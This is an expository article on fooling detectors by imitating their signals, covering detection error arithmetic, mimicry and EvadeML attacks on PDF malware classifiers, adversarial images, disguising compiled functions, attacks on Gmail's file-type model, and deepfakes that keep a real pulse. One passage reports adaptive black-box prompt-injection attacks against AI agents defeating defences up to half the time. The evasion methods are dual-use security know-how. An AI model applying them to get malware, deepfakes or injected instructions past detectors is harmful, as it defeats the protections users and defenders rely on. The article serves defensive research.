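# Imitating the signals that detectors rely on: how far detectors of content and identity can be fooled

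## What a detector measures and what an imitator changes

A detector is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as genuine and forged, by measuring some property of each input. Examples include virus scanners, spam filters, checkers for machine-written essays and the speaker verification that some banks use on their telephone lines. The operator usually wants to know how an input was produced, such as who wrote an essay, which program drew a picture or who spoke into a microphone. The detector has only the finished text, picture or recording, so it relies on a signal, a measurable property that tends to accompany one origin and not the other.

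An imitator gives a forged input the signal of a genuine one. This changes what the detector measures but not where the input came from. People use this technique in fields as different as malicious software, voice cloning and web crawling.

### From a measurement to a decision

A detector turns its input into one number, the score, and then compares the score with a threshold that someone has set. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition for detectors of synthetic speech in which programs from 53 teams had to return only a score for each recording, and the organisers turned the scores into acceptances and rejections. In ASVspoof, a high score indicates genuine speech. More commonly, a high score is evidence of what the operator is looking for, and the detector flags every input above the threshold.

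Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out what the best possible score would be in one case, that of telling machine-written text from human text. Let A(x) be the probability that an AI source produces exactly the text x, and H(x) the probability that a human source does. The ideal score is the logarithm of their ratio:

s(x) = log( A(x) / H(x) )

The log-likelihood ratio is positive when the machine is more likely than a person to produce the text, and negative when a person is more likely to. Nobody knows these probabilities for real prose, so a working detector can only approximate the ratio. Even the ideal rule, which uses the exact ratio, sometimes errs when both sources can produce the same text. If the sources are equally common, its average error is ½(1 − TV), and no detector can do better. TV, the total variation distance, measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities.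 It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text can come from both sources.

An imitator can therefore target the limit itself, by making fakes that resemble genuine inputs so closely in every respect that TV shrinks. This weakens every detector that works from the same observation. Usually, though, it is enough to copy the few properties that an actual detector's score depends on, which is much easier. Such a fake may still differ from genuine inputs in ways that another detector could pick up, so the defender can recover by measuring something else.

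### Error rates

A detector's true positive rate is the share it flags of the inputs it should flag, and its false positive rate is the share it flags of the inputs it should leave alone. Raising the score threshold for flagging an input lowers both rates. Suppose that the scores of genuine items scatter around 0 and those of fakes around 2, in bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 gives a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. Raising it to 2 cuts the false positive rate to 2.3%, but the detector then catches only half of the fakes. At 3, it flags about one genuine item in 740 and 16% of the fakes. Because the curves overlap, no change to the threshold improves both rates at once.

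Researchers use summary figures to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the false positive rate, which is 16% in the example. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) comes from plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses, 1 for one that never ranks a pair wrongly, and 0.92 for the two bell curves. Despite its high AUROC, the detector in the example catches only 16% of the fakes when the operator allows very few false alarms.

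Wang and colleagues stopped using the equal error rate as their main measure because an operator has to set the threshold in advance, without knowing the right answers, and the two errors are seldom equally serious. They replaced it with a weighted sum of the two error rates. The weight depends on how serious each error is and how common the organisers assume fakes to be. With the settings of ASVspoof 5, the rate of rejecting genuine speech counts about 1.9 times as much as the rate of accepting fakes. They compute the sum at the threshold that turns out best on the test recordings and again at a threshold fixed beforehand. The difference between the two results measures how much worse the detector does solely because its threshold was badly placed.

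### When fakes are rare

How likely an alarm is to be right depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of fakes among all the items checked. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are fake, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the fakes and 999 of the 99,900 genuine items, so 8.7% of its alarms are right. If the makers of the fakes learn to imitate the signal and the true positive rate falls to 20%, the detector flags only 20 fakes but still raises 999 false alarms, so 2.0% of its alarms are right.

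The number of undetected fakes rises from 5 to 80, but the operator might not notice. The total number of alarms falls by only 7%, from 1,094 to 1,019, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through the same arithmetic for programs that detect break-ins on computer systems. He assumed a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, around 2% are right. Catching only 70% of intrusions matters far less, lowering the share of correct alarms from two-thirds to 58% at the 1 in 100,000 rate. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor, and he expected staff to start ignoring a system that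 raises too many of them. A successful imitation, however, can push the detection rate far below 70%.

Alarms from the same kind of detector are right much more often where fakes are common. Schnell calculates that for a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, 16% of alarms are right if 1% of essays are machine-written, and 95% are right if half are.

The false positive rate is also easier to measure than the true positive rate, because a tester needs only inputs known not to be fake. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses 30 crawls of the web made between 2019 and 2021, before capable language models existed, so every flag on those pages is an error. To measure the true positive rate, a tester has to collect fakes, and the result is established only for those fakes, which came from particular tools and from people who may have had no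 reason to evade detection. Adding a second detector helps less than one might hope. The same paper found that its two detectors' flags on machine-written benchmark texts had correlations between 0.18 and 0.56, meaning that texts that were easy for one to detect tended to be easy for the other.

### Removal, forgery and impersonation

Removal means changing an input so that the detector no longer finds the signal that would identify it. Forgery, often called spoofing in the research literature, means adding a signal so that the detector attributes the input to a particular source that did not make it. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) study both attacks on programs that identify which image generator made a picture. They count removal as successful if the program gives any answer other than the true source, and forgery as successful only if it names the source the attacker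 chose. In both cases, the alteration must stay below a fixed size so that the picture remains usable. Forgery has the stricter condition and was harder to achieve in their experiments.

Removal and forgery harm different people. A removal harms whoever takes the item for something it is not, such as a reader who believes an invented photograph. A forgery harms the party that the detector names, such as a company whose generator appears to have produced an abusive image it never made. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of methods for labelling media, also describes attacks that make an authentic recording appear synthetic, which can harm the people who made it and the public that dismisses it. Forgery creates false positives on purpose, so a low false positive rate on honest material does not show that a detector can resist it.

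Impersonation means passing an identity check as another person or organisation. It harms both the party that relied on the check and the one impersonated. For example, when an attacker imitates a customer's voice to deceive a bank, the bank loses money and its records show the customer as the caller. Wang and colleagues note that current voice cloning needs only a few seconds of the victim's speech.

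### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and can calculate how each small change to an input affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings but may still be able to submit inputs and observe the results. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to get an input past an image classifier or similar model. Attackers can also train a substitute detector, find inputs that defeat it, and try them on the real one. This often works because separately trained models learn similar boundaries between classes. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before a watermark detector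 is opened to the public, because public access would let attackers query it too.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker can also learn enough through trial and error against the working defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) deals with hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Its adaptive attacks were black-box procedures that used the outcome of each attempt to revise the next. They succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had stopped most of a fixed set of benchmark attacks.

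Accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't measure how easily a detector can be fooled. A test set is a sample of what people or programs happened to produce, so a high score means that the detector separates typical inputs well. An attacker searches for untypical inputs and needs only one that the detector gets wrong. The most accurate of the 14 methods that Yao and Juarez tested, a neural network known as Wang20, named the right generator for 98.47% of unaltered face images from 12 generators. They then attacked images that it had classified correctly. Faint random noise fooled it in only 0.67% of cases, but mild blurring, compression or resizing fooled it in a third to a half of cases, with enormous variation between runs. Changes calculated with full access to the network fooled it every time, and changes calculated on a substitute, without access to Wang20, fooled it in 78% of cases on average.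 None of these alterations noticeably spoiled the picture. NIST describes the wider field as having a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

### By-products, planted marks and proofs

How hard a signal is to imitate depends a good deal on its source. Some signals are unplanned by-products, such as the faint change of colour that a pulse causes in a filmed face. A by-product can be excellent evidence while fakes lack it, but imitators can copy it once they know detectors use it, and a better generator may reproduce it without anyone intending it to.

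A watermark is a signal added on purpose, such as a slight preference for certain words in a language model's text. In Schnell's terms, a watermark changes the machine's probabilities A(x). A useful one moves them away from the human probabilities, while an imitator tries to bring them closer. Many watermarks depend on a secret key, but the detector still looks for a statistical pattern in the content, and an attacker may learn that pattern from the marked texts and pictures that reach the public.

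The remaining kind of signal is a proof that nobody can produce without a secret, such as the digital signature that a web crawler can attach to its requests. The signer computes the signature from the message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a valid signature guarantees that the holder of the private key signed this message and that nobody has altered it since, provided that the key has stayed secret. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes how an authority can also issue a certificate that links the public key to a named person or company.

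Copying an old signature onto a new message fails because the signature fits only the message from which the signer computed it. But anyone can easily strip a signed record from a photograph, leaving it without a record, like most others. Young and colleagues therefore rate signed records as resistant to forgery but not to removal. They credit watermarks with surviving the routine processing of online platforms, but not with resisting forgery. They add that a valid record does not prove the content is true, since the record can be only as reliable as the signer.

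## Malicious files that copy harmless ones

A PDF can contain scripts as well as text and pictures, and attackers use these scripts to exploit flaws in the program that opens the file. *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* (2012) recounts that the developer of the detector PDFRate began work in 2009, when targeted attackers were exploiting one previously unknown PDF flaw after another. Malicious code is difficult to search for when each attack uses new code, so Smutz and Stavrou (2012), in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features*, relied on by-products, such as a file's layout and what it records about its author. Their conference paper of the same title reports classification rates well above 99% on more than 5,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless documents.

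PDFRate measured 202 features of a file, including its size, the number of characters in the author's name, the creation date, and how often and where certain keywords occurred. It fed these to 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of files, and the score was the percentage of trees that classified the file as malicious. To save time, PDFRate searched the raw bytes for text patterns instead of interpreting the file as a PDF reader would, so text that a PDF reader would never process could affect the score.

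### The mimicry attack

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, exploited this difference. They assumed an attacker who knows many of the features, 135 of which were public, but has neither the training files nor the trained model. By adding text that PDF readers skip, they could set 35 of the features to almost any value and increase another 33 without changing how the document opened or behaved.

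For each attack, software took the feature values of a malicious file, replaced as many as it could with those of a harmless file, and built a real PDF to match. The match was never exact, because features depend on one another. Lengthening the author's name, for instance, makes the file bigger, which shifts the relative position of every keyword. Šrndić and Laskov therefore merged each malicious file with 30 different harmless ones, scored the results on their own detector, and sent only the best to PDFRate.

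They tried this on 100 malicious files. PDFRate's scores fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33%, and to about 28% when the attacker also had the training data and knew the type of classifier. PDFRate gave its users a percentage without a cut-off, so these results do not give a single evasion rate. If the cut-off were a simple majority of trees, at least half of the altered files would have passed as harmless.

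A low score shows that a detector was fooled only if the altered file still works. If the changes have broken the exploit, the file is harmless and the detector is right. Researchers check this by opening each file in a sandbox, an isolated system where they can watch what it does. Šrndić and Laskov submitted every malicious file to Wepawet, an online analysis service, before and after the changes, and found that all the exploits still worked. Other ways of making such files are less reliable. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested 500 files that an earlier team had made by injecting a malicious script into harmless documents, and only 376 of them showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox.

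Tong and colleagues mainly used a stronger attack called EvadeML. It randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects inside a malicious PDF, taking parts from harmless files. It then keeps the variants that the detector rates as most harmless and that still behave maliciously in the sandbox, and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. The attacker sees the detector's scores but not its inner workings. EvadeML got 98 of 100 malicious files past a reconstruction of PDFRate.

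It also beat detectors that examine a document's logical structure, meaning which objects refer to which. Šrndić and Laskov had built one of these themselves, called SL2013. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013) explains that it looks for the side effects of malicious content on the structure, not for the content itself. EvadeML got 84 of 100 files past SL2013 and 98 past its successor, Hidost, which its designers meant to be harder to evade.

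### Retraining and conserved features

The developers of PDFRate anticipated an attacker who sets the six most informative features to values typical of harmless files, so they added examples of this to the training data, labelled as malicious. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that the defence works against that specific attack, but their own attack reduced detection accuracy to below 10%.

A more general defence simulates the attacker. The defender takes the features m of a malicious file and looks for altered features x that make the following sum as small as possible:

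Q(x) = f(x) + λ · Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)²

Here f(x) is the detector's score, which is high for malicious files, and λ sets the penalty for each change. The defender adds the resulting x to the training data as malicious, retrains the detector, and repeats the process until the search finds no new evasions. This feature-space attack is fast because nobody has to build or run a file, but for the same reason the resulting feature values may describe a file that cannot exist. When Šrndić and Laskov ran a related calculation on PDFRate's features, the result included a file size of −426,760 bytes.

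Tong and colleagues brought the simulation closer to real files by using conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. To find them, the researchers deleted a malicious PDF's objects one at a time and ran each resulting file in the sandbox. If the malware still worked, the object was dispensable. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file and ran the sandbox again. A feature counted as conserved for that file only if deletion and replacement each stopped the malicious behaviour. The researchers merged the lists from many files and dropped any feature that was dispensable at least three times as often as it was necessary.

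Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features were conserved, along with 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of the 135 in a version of PDFRate that records only whether each feature is present. Most of these features involve scripts and the actions that start when a document opens. Ordinary statistical selection would have missed most of those in SL2013, since only three of the eight features that a standard method ranked most useful were conserved. Tong and colleagues explain that the features that best separate malicious from harmless files often reflect attackers' laziness, such as leaving out the author's name, and are easy to change. Some conserved features hardly separate the two classes, such as the presence of pages, which every document needs.

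A detector that used only the eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of unaltered malicious files at a false positive rate of 4%. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and changed only the simulated attacker, which could now alter any feature except the conserved ones. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

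| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space attacks | Feature-space attacks, conserved features fixed | EvadeML itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | not defined | 96% |
| PDFRate, present-or-absent features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

For the two structural detectors, holding the conserved features fixed during simulated attacks closed most or all of the gap between retraining on simulated attacks and retraining on real ones. PDFRate resisted EvadeML without this restriction, but plain feature-space retraining made it noticeably less accurate on ordinary files at very low false positive rates, where a mail scanner has to operate. In the version of PDFRate that records only whether each feature is present, holding the conserved features fixed removed most of that loss. The loss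 probably occurred because an unrestricted simulation can remove the script and still label the file malicious, which trains the detector to flag harmless documents.

Retraining on EvadeML stopped at least 96% of its attacks on every detector that needed retraining, but it gave much less protection against other attacks. MalGAN, a neural network that learns which harmless features to add, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time. It never evaded the detectors retrained with conserved features, although in this test it altered only lists of features, not actual PDFs. The 376 working files with injected scripts also defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors.

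Tong and colleagues then devised an attack that disguises the keywords that PDFRate's conserved features depend on. The attack always defeated a detector that used only those features, but the full detector, retrained with them, still stopped 98% of the attacks. The result surprised them, and they suggest conserved features may be only part of the solution. Much of the benefit seems to come from training against a wide range of simulated changes, while the conserved features keep the simulation realistic.

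### Copying the outputs of clean images

Retraining fared much worse in a 2019 test with images. An adversarial image contains small, calculated changes that make a classifier give it the wrong label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann had proposed detecting such images by adding random noise and measuring how the classifier's logits, its raw scores for each possible label, changed. Noise tends to undo the attacker's changes, so the logits of an adversarial image shift towards the true label. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they reported detecting 99% of adversarial images with a false positive rate of 1%.

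Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacked this detector with full knowledge of the classifier and the defence. For each class, they averaged the logits of clean images with and without noise. They then altered each picture, by at most about 3% of the range of pixel values, until its logits came close to both averages for the false class they had chosen. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at most 2.2% of these pictures, so it flagged them less often than clean images.

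Roth and colleagues had considered an attacker who knows about the defence, but only one who makes the false label withstand noise. Their detector still caught 49% to 88% of images from that attack at the same false positive rate, depending on how much noise it added. Copying the whole pattern of clean logits was far more effective.

Hosseini and colleagues next trained a new detector on their own imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them. They then used an adaptive attack, which altered the picture to lower the new detector's score as well, and detection fell to 1.7%. Finally, they repeated both steps 25 times, training the detector on 1,000 new attacks each time. The resulting detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of images made to evade it.

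Tong and colleagues had also retrained SL2013 for ten rounds against new runs of the same attack, after which EvadeML failed on 96% of files. One reason for the difference is that a malicious PDF must still contain a script that runs and something that starts it, so some of its features cannot match those of an ordinary document. An adversarial image has to look unchanged to a person and receive the wrong label, but neither requirement prevents its logits from behaving like those of a clean image. Hosseini and colleagues point out that a network can classify well without the property this detector measures. Each round of retraining therefore blocked one way of imitating clean logits but left others available.

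The attackers also differed in strength. Hosseini and colleagues could calculate which change to each pixel would lower the detector's score, whereas EvadeML made random edits and saw only the results. Giving EvadeML more generations made little difference against the retrained SL2013, but an attacker with full access might do better. The EvadeML-trained detectors that MalGAN defeated had much the same weakness as the image detector, because they had learned to recognise only one way of imitating harmless input.

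### Compiled functions that pass as others

More recent work has extended mimicry to compiled code without requiring the attacker to know which features the detector uses. A compiler turns a program's functions, units of code that each do one job, into machine instructions. Binary function classifiers summarise each function's instructions as a list of numbers and look for known functions with similar numbers. Analysts can use these classifiers to find malicious code or known security flaws in software whose source code they do not have.

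*Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) presents Kelpie, a program that disguises one function, the payload, as another, the target. Kelpie first adds branches and loops that never run, until the payload's layout matches the target's. It then inserts instructions so that the mix of instructions in each part of the code resembles the target's, placing them where they cannot overwrite any value the payload still needs. The method is designed to preserve what the payload does, so it does not rely on the sandbox test used in the PDF attacks. The attacker needs the source code of both functions but never queries the classifier and knows nothing about its design or training.

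Sauger and colleagues defined their own measure, the Model Attack Rate of Success, because ordinary error rates do not measure whether a disguised function passes for its intended target. It is the share of disguised functions that the classifier matches with the target and no longer matches with the original payload. A function that matches both counts as confusion, and one that matches neither counts as evasion.

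Sauger and colleagues measured success rates of 25% to 74%, with an average of 40%, across eight classifiers and about 10,000 disguised functions. AUROC fell from 0.85–1.00 on unaltered functions to 0.10–0.42 on disguised ones. Values below 0.5 mean that the classifiers tended to rate a disguised function as more similar to its target than to its original. OLLVM, a widely used tool for making code hard to analyse, could hide functions from the classifiers but almost never made them match a chosen target.

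In a smaller test, the researchers took 60 functions with known security flaws and disguised each as its own repaired version. The AUC of the classifier Asm2vec fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and 26% of the disguises fully succeeded. The AUC of VulSeeker, a tool built specifically to find vulnerable functions, fell from 1.00 to 0.50, and the same share of disguises succeeded. The results for three other classifiers are less informative about Kelpie, because their AUCs were only 0.56 to 0.72 before the attack.

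Neither half of the method was reliable alone. Copying the layout of branches left most payloads closer to their originals than to their targets. Copying the mix of instructions often hid the payload but seldom made the classifier match it to the target. Retraining on Kelpie's output affected three classifiers very differently. For GMN, which compares the branching structure of two functions directly, successful mimicry in a search for the ten most similar functions fell from 39% to about 5%, while AUC fell slightly. HermesSim became much better at recognising the disguised payloads, but its AUC dropped sharply, and the Zeek classifier's output became nearly random. GMN's improvement is comparable to the 62.7% that Hosseini and colleagues achieved before they adapted their attack, since the test used the same kind of disguise as the training.

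Kelpie can add branches to the payload but cannot remove any, so it fails when the target function is too small. An attacker can often choose a larger target or divide the payload. Sauger and colleagues divided a keylogger, which records what a user types, and a wiper, which destroys data, and hid the parts in two open-source programs. An attacker who wants a flawed function to pass as its repaired version has less freedom, because the repaired version has to be the target.

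The functions in the study also made no system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact another computer. Much malware cannot work without these calls, so they could play the same role as scripts in a malicious PDF. Because Kelpie does not change a function's behaviour, a sandbox that recognises the original should also recognise the disguised version.

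### The file-type check in Gmail

All of these tests except the one on PDFRate used research systems or reconstructions. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Gmail's attachment scanner. Gmail checks a file for signs of known malware, identifies its type, then sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. A neural network called Magika helps identify the type by reading 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file. According to Google, Magika's accuracy allowed specialised scanners to examine 11% more files.

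The attack made Magika misclassify a malicious file as another type, so that a PDF might go to a scanner for Windows programs. The file did not have to resemble a harmless one, because the scanner that would have recognised the malware never received it. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, a figure that applies to Magika alone. Working with Gmail's researchers and sending files only to themselves, Nasr and colleagues showed that such files could also pass the entire system. They could calculate the changes exactly because Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail was using.

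Google has since deployed a hardened version of Magika and keeps parts of it secret. An attacker with ample resources needs to change 50 bytes to fool this version 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of bytes changed, but acknowledge that malware authors can change thousands without breaking a file. They aimed to make attacks hard enough that Magika is no longer the weakest part of the system, and do not claim that it can't be fooled. They also note that there are very few known cases of criminals computing such attacks against a working service, and that the usual explanation is that easier methods exist.

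## Deepfake videos that carry a real heartbeat

The attackers described so far copied harmless files and images on purpose, but software can also copy a signal by accident. A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced or animated someone's face. A face swap starts from a driving video, which is footage of a real person whose head movements and expressions the fake will keep. The camera also records that person's pulse, as faint changes in skin colour. Some detectors treat a pulse as evidence that a video is genuine, but a face swap can carry over the pulse from the driving video.

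### Reading a pulse from a video

Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) measures a pulse without touching the skin. Each heartbeat briefly raises the volume of blood in the face, which changes the skin's colour slightly because blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it.

Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, built a program that measures this change. It finds facial landmarks in every frame, covers the face with a mesh of 918 triangles and warps each triangle to a fixed position, so that head movements don't register as changes of colour. It then averages the colour of the whole face to get one red, one green and one blue value per frame.

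The next step separates the pulse from changes in the lighting. A common formula, called CHROM, divides each colour by its average over time to get R, G and B, and then computes:

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

s = X − αY

Here α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. If the light becomes 1% brighter, R, G and B all rise by 1%, and so do X and Y. When such brightness changes dominate, α is close to 1 and the changes cancel out in s. Blood affects the three colours unequally, so the pulse remains. Seibold and colleagues used a related formula called POS.

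A filter then keeps only frequencies between 0.7 and 3 Hz, or 42 to 180 beats per minute. The program splits each ten-second stretch of the signal into its component frequencies and takes the strongest as the heart rate, so a peak at 1.2 Hz means 72 beats per minute. It also measures two patches of background and subtracts their frequencies from those of the face to remove disturbances from the camera or video compression.

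After filtering, even pure noise has a strongest frequency between 42 and 180 beats per minute, so the result always looks like a heart rate. To show that the signal comes from a heart, researchers have to compare it with an electrocardiogram (ECG) or readings from a sensor on the skin.

### The claim that deepfakes have no pulse

Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019), in *FakeCatcher*, likened the pulse to the mark on a banknote. They argued that biology puts this mark on every genuine video, while generators have no model of how it works. They claimed that fakes preserve biological signals neither across the face nor over time. Their detector extracts a CHROM signal from each of 32 patches in the middle of the face, arranges the signals and their frequencies as an image, and passes it to a neural network. It classified 96% of videos correctly on FaceForensics, a standard research collection, and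 91% on a set that the team had gathered from the web. Several other groups reached similar conclusions about the missing heartbeat. Intel later turned FakeCatcher into a product, also claiming 96% accuracy.

FakeCatcher's overall accuracy hid many false alarms on some material. On Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity face swaps, it caught 99.4% of the fakes but also flagged 23.6% of the genuine videos as fake. Ciftci and colleagues attributed such errors to head movements and changing light, and on Celeb-DF also to training data with more than six fakes for every genuine video.

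### A pulse from the driving video

Seibold and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and Humboldt University in Berlin tested the claim on newer and better fakes. They filmed twelve people talking and reading in a studio, and took ECG and skin-sensor readings from some of them. They made 858 face swaps from this footage and compared them with 156 unaltered videos. For each pair of people, they trained a network that condenses a frame and then redraws it with the other person's face. They made another 32 fakes with DeepFaceLive, an open-source program for live face swaps, which attackers can also use against online identity checks.

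The measured heart rate differed from the reference by an average of 1.80 beats per minute in genuine videos, 1.85 in the first kind of fake and 3.24 in the DeepFaceLive fakes. For the fakes, the reference was the pulse of the person in the driving video. The heart rate in the fakes tended to rise and fall with the rate measured in the driving video, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the first kind and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive.

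A seated person's heart rate changes little, so an estimate can stay within two beats per minute of it and still miss its small variations. This could explain why the fakes with the smaller error had the weaker correlation. DeepFaceLive may also have reproduced disturbances in the driving video along with the pulse, in which case both videos would give the same wrong reading.

In one recording, the driver's pulse, at about 59 beats per minute, was twice as strong as a background disturbance at about 150. The pulse survived in the fake, but at a strength similar to the disturbance's, and it stood out clearly only after the program subtracted the background.

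The pulse was copied unintentionally. The software redraws each frame of the fake from the matching frame of the driving video, so small changes in skin tone can carry over with the expression. Some of the measured pulse may also come from the margin of original skin that the blending method leaves around the new face.

A median correlation of 0.55 is far from an exact match, although Fraunhofer HHI's press release *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025) said that the heart rate patterns "matched exactly". *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir, 2026), a later study with more people, found a larger loss of the pulse. Its fakes were made from recordings of 81 people whose pulse a contact sensor had measured. The average heart rate error was 3.13 beats per minute in the genuine videos, 5.70 in face swaps and 12.51 in motion transfers, which animate a person with movements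 taken from someone else's video. The face swaps had therefore kept much of the original pulse, and the motion transfers had lost most of it. Yang and colleagues had no pulse readings for the people who supplied the movements, so they could not check whether the motion transfers had picked up those people's pulse.

They also tried to separate genuine videos from fakes by how far the measured pulse wave departed from the true one. The best such measure reached an AUROC of 0.934 for motion transfers but only 0.655 for face swaps. It also needs the sensor reading, which nobody has for a video found online. A neural network trained on features from a pulse-measuring model did much better on face swaps, with an AUROC of 0.893. The network may have detected subtler damage to the pulse or learned something unrelated to the heart.

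### Studio footage and compressed video

The Berlin recordings were close to ideal for rPPG, with an industrial camera, even LED lighting, a white background and people who hardly moved. They show that a face swap can carry a pulse, but with only twelve people they cannot show how often fakes in circulation carry one. Compression matters most, because it discards the kind of faint colour change that rPPG depends on. Seibold and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the pulse in fakes partly because they worked with low-quality video.

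In older public collections, the researchers could extract a heart rate from every genuine video and most fakes, but had no ECG to check it against. For the published fakes in KoDF, a large Korean collection, they could not identify the driving videos, so they could judge only whether the heart rate was plausible. In fakes from FaceForensics++, the successor to FaceForensics, the correlation with the driving video ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. The pulse also varied implausibly for people at rest, which suggests that some of these readings were noise.

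A missing pulse is weak evidence that a compressed video is fake, because compression can also erase a real pulse. Demir, one of FakeCatcher's designers, acknowledges in ITPro's *How Intel's FakeCatcher hopes to eradicate real-time deepfakes* that the detector is less accurate on compressed videos if it was trained only on uncompressed ones. She says that adding compressed videos to the training set restores its accuracy.

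Detectors might still be able to spot fakes by a weaker pulse, but the Berlin figures on this are inconsistent. In the article's text, the average signal-to-noise ratio is −1.97 decibels for genuine videos and −3.35 for deepfakes, meaning that the noise was stronger than the pulse in both. In its table, the averages for the team's own recordings are all positive, at 5.6 for originals and 3.6 for fakes with the first method, and 8.9 and 7.8 with DeepFaceLive. Seibold and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Both sets show a cleaner pulse in genuine videos, but by only one or two decibels, and the order is reversed for one group of older fakes in the table.

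### Flicker faster than any heartbeat

If face swaps can keep a pulse, FakeCatcher's high accuracy may come from something other than the heartbeat, as an experiment by its designers suggests. Ciftci and colleagues tested how often their best measure could pick out the fake in a pair of videos, one genuine and one fake. It was right for 88.5% of pairs when it used only frequencies from 1.05 to 3.04 Hz, the range of a normal heart rate. With only those from 4.68 to 15 Hz, this rose to 94.9%, almost as high as with all frequencies together. Seibold and colleagues, who drew attention to this result, equate 4.68 Hz with 180 beats per minute, but it is 281, faster than any human pulse.

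The measure was thus responding largely to rapid colour changes that no heart produces. Ciftci and colleagues knew that such changes were useful, and left out some of the usual steps for cleaning an rPPG signal so that they would keep what they called generative noise. But they did not run their detector on whole frames, reasoning that the background contains no biological signal.

In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) made that comparison with simpler detectors of their own. They were especially interested in talking-face fakes, in which software animates a single photograph to match a sound recording. These fakes have no driving video to copy a pulse from, so a detector that looks for missing pulses should do best on them, and a better pulse meter should make a better detector. They trained one small neural network on CHROM signals and another on the output of RhythmFormer,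 a model built to extract pulses. The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of fake, where face reenactment means animating a still face with movements from a video.

| Kind of fake | CHROM, face | CHROM, background | CHROM, face, 0.7–4 Hz | CHROM, face, 4–12 Hz | RhythmFormer, face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking face | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.943 | 0.992 | 0.869 |
| Face reenactment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 0.996 | 0.701 |
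| Face swap | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.547 | 0.798 | 0.509 |

For the two kinds of fake made from a still picture, the background was as informative as the face, and the more accurate pulse meter was worse at detecting fakes. Shuffling the frames reduced the AUROC for talking faces to 0.521, so the detector relied on how colour changed from one frame to the next. On face swaps, RhythmFormer did no better than guessing. The swaps may have kept the driver's pulse, or compression may have hidden the pulse in both genuine and fake videos.

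Harraq and Aldwairi then altered the extracted colour signals to see what changed the detector's decision. Adding an artificial pulse to talking-face fakes raised the share that passed as genuine only from 2.0% to 2.5%. Removing all frequencies above 8 Hz raised it to 97%. When they added the fakes' fastest flicker to genuine signals, the detector flagged 99.8% of them. An imitator would thus gain far more by smoothing the colours than by copying a heartbeat. However, as with the feature-space attacks on PDF detectors, these tests changed only the measurements, and nobody had to produce an altered video.

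To find where the flicker comes from, they regenerated 199 genuine videos with two animation programs. When a program animated the face from the first frame alone, the detector distinguished the result from the original with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.93. When one of the programs instead rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUROC was 0.58, which is consistent with chance. Harraq and Aldwairi suggest that the small colour errors in one animated frame are unrelated to those in the next. A face swap, by contrast, takes each frame from continuous footage, which would explain why it can keep a pulse and why it flickers less.

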